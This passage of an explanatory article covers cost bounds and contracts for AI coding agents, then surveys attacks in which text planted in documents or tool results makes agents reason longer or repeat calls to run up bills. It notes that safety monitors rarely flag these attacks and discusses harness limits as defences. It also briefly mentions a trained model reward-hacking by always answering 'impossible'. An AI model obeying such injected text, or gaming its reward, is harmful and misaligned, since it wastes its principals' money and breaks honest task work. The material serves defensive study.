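Reimbursing costs removes this risk for the company but gives it no reason to economise. Paying by the token is worse, because the company earns a margin on every token and so profits from waste. US federal agencies may not use contracts that set the contractor's profit as a percentage of its costs.

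A menu lets the company choose between contracts after inspecting the bug. Suppose the owner offers either a fixed $5 or reimbursement of costs plus $1. A display bug costs $3.42 on average, so the company chooses the fixed price, which leaves a profit of $1.58 rather than $1. On a checkout bug, the company would lose $6.43 at the fixed price, so it chooses reimbursement. The owner also learns from the choice which kind of bug she has.

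The table shows what the owner would pay per bug on average. The last column assumes that the agent uses 30% more tokens than necessary whenever she reimburses its costs.

| Contract | With no waste | With waste when she reimburses costs |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed price, company accepts every bug | $7.37 | $7.37 |
| Fixed price high enough for every bug, company may decline after inspection | $12.43 | $12.43 |
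| Costs plus $1 | $7.37 | $9.28 |
| Menu: fixed $5, or costs plus $1 | $7.74 | $9.00 |

The menu costs more than plain reimbursement if the agent is careful anyway, because the owner has to leave the company some extra profit to make it choose the fixed price. The menu costs less once waste is serious enough. It also means she only has to audit the bills for the seven checkout bugs. On the other 12, the company pays for any waste, but she has to watch more closely for poor work.

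### Paying a company and training a model

All these payments give an incentive to the company that sells the agent's work, not to the model. The company can respond by changing the model, the harness, the instructions or its prices. Telling an agent in its prompt that an overrun will cost $30 may affect its behaviour, but the model doesn't bear the loss, and it doesn't learn from the overrun unless somebody uses the result to train it.

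A developer could use the same charge as a penalty in reinforcement learning. The model would then tend to learn whatever lowered its average charge in training, including shortcuts. If the reward ignored success, the best policy would be to stop at once with a bound of zero. The model in *BAGEN* learned a similar shortcut, answering "impossible" every time. Rewarding success would prevent this only to the extent that the test of success was reliable. Training would also be noisy, because with a bound near the right level, only about one run in ten exceeds it, and each overrun has a large effect.

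The developer can avoid some of these problems by separating the forecast from the work. One model, or a separate session of the same model, inspects the bug and gives the bound, and its training reward is the negative of the charge. Another does the work without seeing the bound, and is rewarded for a successful fix, minus the cost of the work. The forecaster can't lower its charge by stopping the work early, and training doesn't encourage the worker to spend up to the bound or give up there. The harness can still enforce a cap on the worker, set well above the bound so that the developer can see how often the work exceeds the bound.

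## What happens to a bound when someone tries to run up the cost?

An outsider can also make a run expensive. The shop's agent reads customer emails, supplier web pages, add-on instructions and tool results, much of it written by people the owner has never met. One of them could write text that makes the agent reason longer, repeat calls or buy things the task doesn't need. The attacker doesn't need the owner's password, because the agent does the spending.

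The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), which ranks software security risks, calls the underlying weakness unbounded consumption. OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* defines it as an application letting users run a model excessively and without control, which can cause financial losses, make the service unavailable or help someone copy the model. OWASP calls an attack intended to run up the bill "denial of wallet". Unbounded consumption was tenth on the 2025 list and is sixth on the 2026 list, according to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*. The definition refers to users, but someone can attack an agent without using the application.

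### How far attacks have raised costs

*OverThink* (Kumar, Roh and colleagues, 2025) hid hard, irrelevant problems in documents that models consulted to answer questions. The models worked on these problems in their hidden reasoning, and their answers mostly stayed as accurate as before. On one set of questions, OpenAI's o1 used an average of 7,440 reasoning tokens instead of 160 and still got every answer right.

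In a 2026 revision, the team attacked coding agents through the files they read. Reasoning tokens rose by up to 4.3 times for Codex, 2.8 times for Claude Code and 12.7 times for OpenCode, an open-source agent. Every finished program passed its tests, so the owner would have noticed only the higher bill. Newer models were no more resistant. Under the same attack, Anthropic's Fable 5 used 3,900 tokens, compared with 1,710 for the much older Claude 3.7.

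The length limit on a reply caps what an attack on that reply can cost, but an attack through a tool can cost more because the agent may call the tool many times. *Beyond Max Tokens* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) simulated a tool that required several needless, wordy steps before it returned its result. Six models wrote between 66 and 658 times as many tokens as usual and still completed most tasks. The ratios are this large partly because the ordinary tasks were tiny. In the most extreme case, output rose from 87 tokens to 57,255.

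*Clawdrain* (Dong et al., 2026) tested a similar attack in OpenClaw, a working agent program, using commercial models and real bills. Median input rose 2.7 to 16.4 times, depending on the model. Some agents reduced the waste by writing a script to do the needless steps.

In *Persistent Billable State* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), the attacker usually controlled only the results of a tool that the principal had already approved. In one test, 400 tokens of padding in the first result stayed in the history, and the model reread them in each of the next three calls. When every result carried padding, the fourth call contained 1,214 extra tokens.

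Of 69 attacked sessions with known prices, 51 cost more than $0.10, and the most expensive cost $3.40. Nine ordinary sessions, on a different task, cost at most $0.025 each. Much of the added cost probably came from making the agent run for more turns, because attacks raised costs by at most 31% when Zhang and colleagues compared sessions that all had four turns. They didn't estimate how often anyone attempts such attacks.

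### Bounds based on ordinary runs

The rank rule's guarantee requires exchangeable runs, and an attacked run isn't exchangeable with a record of ordinary ones. Suppose the owner's $14 bound covers 90% of ordinary bugs, and an attacker reaches a random 5% of her runs and makes all of them overrun. Coverage falls to 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5%. More generally, if the attacker reaches a share *p* of runs, and a share *c* of those still stays within the bound, coverage is

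(1 − *p*)(1 − α) + *pc*.

The owner can allow for this by raising her target for ordinary runs to 0.90/0.95, or 94.7%. With her 19 past runs, the rank rule then sets the bound at $31, the highest cost in the record. If the attacker could make more than 10% of runs exceed any bound, no target for ordinary runs would keep overall coverage at 90%.

She also has to guess the 5%. An attacker may do nothing for months and then attack every run in the week of the sale. The attacker could also lower coverage to 85% with the same number of attacks by picking only bugs that would otherwise have stayed within the bound.

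Attacked runs also distort the record used to set later bounds. If an attacker had made the two cheapest of the 19 bugs cost $200 each, the 18th smallest cost, which sets the 90% bound, would be $200. The owner could leave attacked runs out, but then a company selling the agent's work could call any expensive run an attack. Someone other than the company should decide which runs to leave out, using a rule set beforehand.

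Adaptive conformal inference adjusts the bound after each task. Its long-run guarantee holds however costs change, including under attack, but it may meet that guarantee by giving unlimited bounds. With the step size of 0.05 used earlier, two attacked runs in a row would make the shop's next eight bounds unlimited, even if the attacker did nothing more.

### What an attacker can do to a cap

A sound cap still limits spending, but an attacker can prevent the agent from finishing. Of the shop's 19 bugs, the agent fixed 14 for at most $10 each. If an attacker wastes $7 of every run, the agent has $3 left for the fix, which is enough for only seven of those 14. The share of bugs fixed then falls from 74% to 37%.

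The attack also raises the completion bound. If the agent could promise to fix a bug for at most $8 with 70% coverage, adding $7 of waste to every run would raise that bound to $15. The owner can raise the cap and pay for the waste, or keep the cap and lose the fixes that would now exceed it. Under a fixed price, the company pays for the waste, which gives it more reason to stop early.

An attacker who wants to stay hidden would let the agent finish its task. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, token caps and limits on tool calls kept the cost down, but the attack used as much of the allowance as it could, and the models still completed many tasks. With a $10 cap, the shop's 19 bugs would have cost $5.05 each on average. A hidden attack could raise that average towards $10 without any run exceeding its limit.

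When several agents share one budget, an attack on one can stop them all. If the shop has a monthly limit of $300 and no limit per run, a single attacked run could use up the $300 and leave every agent idle until the next month. With a $10 cap on each run, the attacker would have to attack at least 30 runs to use up the budget.

An attack on some runs can also break the time bounds on others. In the simulation by Zhou and colleagues, ordinary work on the same machines slowed by about half because the attacked runs took up so much memory. If the shop's agent shares machines with an attacked customer, it may miss a deadline even if it uses no more tokens than usual. A time cap could then stop it before it finishes.

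### Detecting the attack

Filters for harmful content mostly miss these attacks. Kumar and colleagues tried three commercial or open-source guardrails, and none flagged the hidden problems. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, safety monitors that read the whole run flagged under 3% of attacks. The extra steps looked like a normal part of using the tool.

Kumar and colleagues also had a model remove irrelevant text from the documents. This stopped the extra reasoning when the attack was written to suit the document, but accuracy fell to about half its usual level. With a general-purpose attack, the extra reasoning remained and accuracy fell to zero. Having a model rewrite the documents worked better. It kept reasoning to at most 1.5 times the usual amount, though accuracy was 40% to 50%. These accuracy figures are noisy, since the undefended model scored 60% without an attack and 100% with one.

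They also suggest using the user's question, which the attacker can't edit, to decide how much reasoning to allow. The shop's harness could set a low reasoning limit for "look up this supplier's price", whatever the supplier's page contains. This assumes that the question shows how hard the task is, so a short question about an unusually complicated price list might get a rushed answer.

### Limits for each tool or source

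The owner can also limit how much any text can cost her, without judging whether it is malicious. Zhang and colleagues built a harness that checks four things before each new call: the size of the prompt, how fast it has grown, the number of tool calls and the cost so far. It stopped all 41 recorded attacks they replayed. Recorded attacks don't change in response to the checks, so the team also wrote seven test runs, most designed to avoid the growth check. The other checks stopped those, and no run cost more than $0.105 against a limit of $0.10.

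These limits can also stop legitimate work. A limit of five tool-using turns in a row interrupted all 60 ordinary tasks that needed 8 to 12 steps. Applying the limit only when the history was also growing quickly interrupted none of them. By itself, the growth check flagged only 2 of 1,050 ordinary runs, but it reacts to any growth above 10,000 tokens in one turn, so the shop's agent would trigger it by opening the 30,000-token log file from the earlier example.

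Most of these limits cover the whole session, so one bad tool can use up the allowance of all the others. A separate limit for each tool partly prevents this. Suppose the harness accepts at most five results from a supplier's price service, each cut to 2,000 tokens. Over a run of 50 turns, rereading those results adds at most about 500,000 tokens, which costs about $0.25 at the earlier prices if the cache works.

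The harness can count a tool's calls, fees and text, but it can't easily detect which text made the agent reason longer or call a different tool. Separate limits therefore need an overall cap as well. Separate limits can also stop legitimate work, for example if the supplier really has a 40-page price list.

Shortening old results makes them cheaper to reread, and the harness doesn't have to refuse any. Zhang and colleagues compared three options: keeping all results in full, deleting old ones, and replacing old ones with short summaries written by ordinary software. Keeping everything cost 21% to 30% more than summarising. On tasks that needed earlier results, agents with summaries succeeded 10 out of 12 times with one provider and 11 out of 12 with the other, but agents succeeded only 2 out of 12 times when the harness deleted the results. The summaries have to keep the facts the agent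 will need later, which is hard to ensure when nobody knows the remaining steps.

The owner can't expect toolmakers to set these limits. The same team examined the full code of 95 public tool servers and related software, and found that 17 had a working safeguard of any of the four kinds and only one limited cost. When the team reported the problem to the maintainers of a widely used toolkit for connecting tools, the maintainers replied that the application should limit what goes back to the model, which here means the owner's harness should do it.

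### Stopping runs that make no progress

A harness can release money in stages, as the agent reaches milestones. Zhang and colleagues ran the same 24 tasks with a fixed budget of $0.10 per task and with a staged budget that started at $0.10 and could rise to $0.16 once the harness had verified progress. The agent completed 13 tasks with the fixed budget and 22 with the staged one. In nine of the failures under the fixed budget, the agent had reached nine of its ten milestones when the money ran out. The staged budget was also larger, so the experiment doesn't show that checking progress helped.

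This defence requires milestones that something outside the agent can check, because a malicious tool can report progress at every step and the agent may believe it. For the discount bug, the harness could count it as a milestone when a failing test passes. But the agent may have to read ten files before it changes any code, and a rule that stops it after eight would also stop a legitimate search for the rounding fault.

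### Calibrating on attacked runs

The owner could also attack her own agent in a sandbox and use the resulting costs to set a bound. If her test attacks quadruple the cost of each of the 19 bugs, the 90% bound for attacked runs is $56. It should hold for real attacks no worse than the tests, but an attacker may find a worse one. It is also far too loose for ordinary bugs, so she might turn down work she would have approved at $14.

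Qian and Xing (2025), in *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*, studied the same idea for predictors whose inputs an attacker alters. Coverage changed steadily with the strength of the attack used in calibration. At a suitable strength, coverage stayed close to the target across a range of later attacks, so the calibration attacks don't have to match the real ones exactly.

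### A stated limit on the attacker

*Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (2025) shows that even changes too small to notice can drastically lower the coverage of conformal prediction. Robust methods widen the prediction enough to guarantee coverage under the worst attack up to a chosen size. *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (2025) gives the usual argument that if the ordinary prediction would have covered the unaltered case, the widened one also covers the altered case, so coverage stays at least as high as before.

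These methods assume that the attacker changes the input but not the true answer, for example by altering a few pixels in a picture of a cat. An attack on an agent changes the true cost, so the owner needs a limit on how much an attacker can add. If that amount is at most *D* and the ordinary bound is *U*, every run that would have cost at most *U* now costs at most *U* + *D*. A bound of *U* + *D* therefore keeps 90% coverage even if the attacker affects every run.

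The owner could instead keep the $14 bound and work out how much coverage she might lose. *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (2025) does this for altered inputs, with a guarantee that holds for attacks of every size at once. The last column below gives a rough equivalent for the shop, assuming the attacker adds the full amount to every run.

| Most the attacker can add | Bound with 90% coverage | Approximate coverage of $14 |
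|---|---|---|
| $0 | $14 | 90% |
| $3 | $17 | 85% |
| $7 | $21 | 75% |
| $10 | $24 | 50% |

The harness has to enforce the limit on the attacker. For example, it could have a separate agent read each supplier's page under a $1 cap and pass only a price to the main agent. With at most three readings per run, an attacker who controls the pages can add at most $3, so the owner can quote a bound of $17. This bound assumes that a false or missing price doesn't make the main agent work longer, and that outsiders can't reach it in any other way. The $1 cap may also cut off the reading of a long page that no attacker has altered. Even if the bound holds, an attacker can use up all three readings and leave the main agent without the price it needs to finish.
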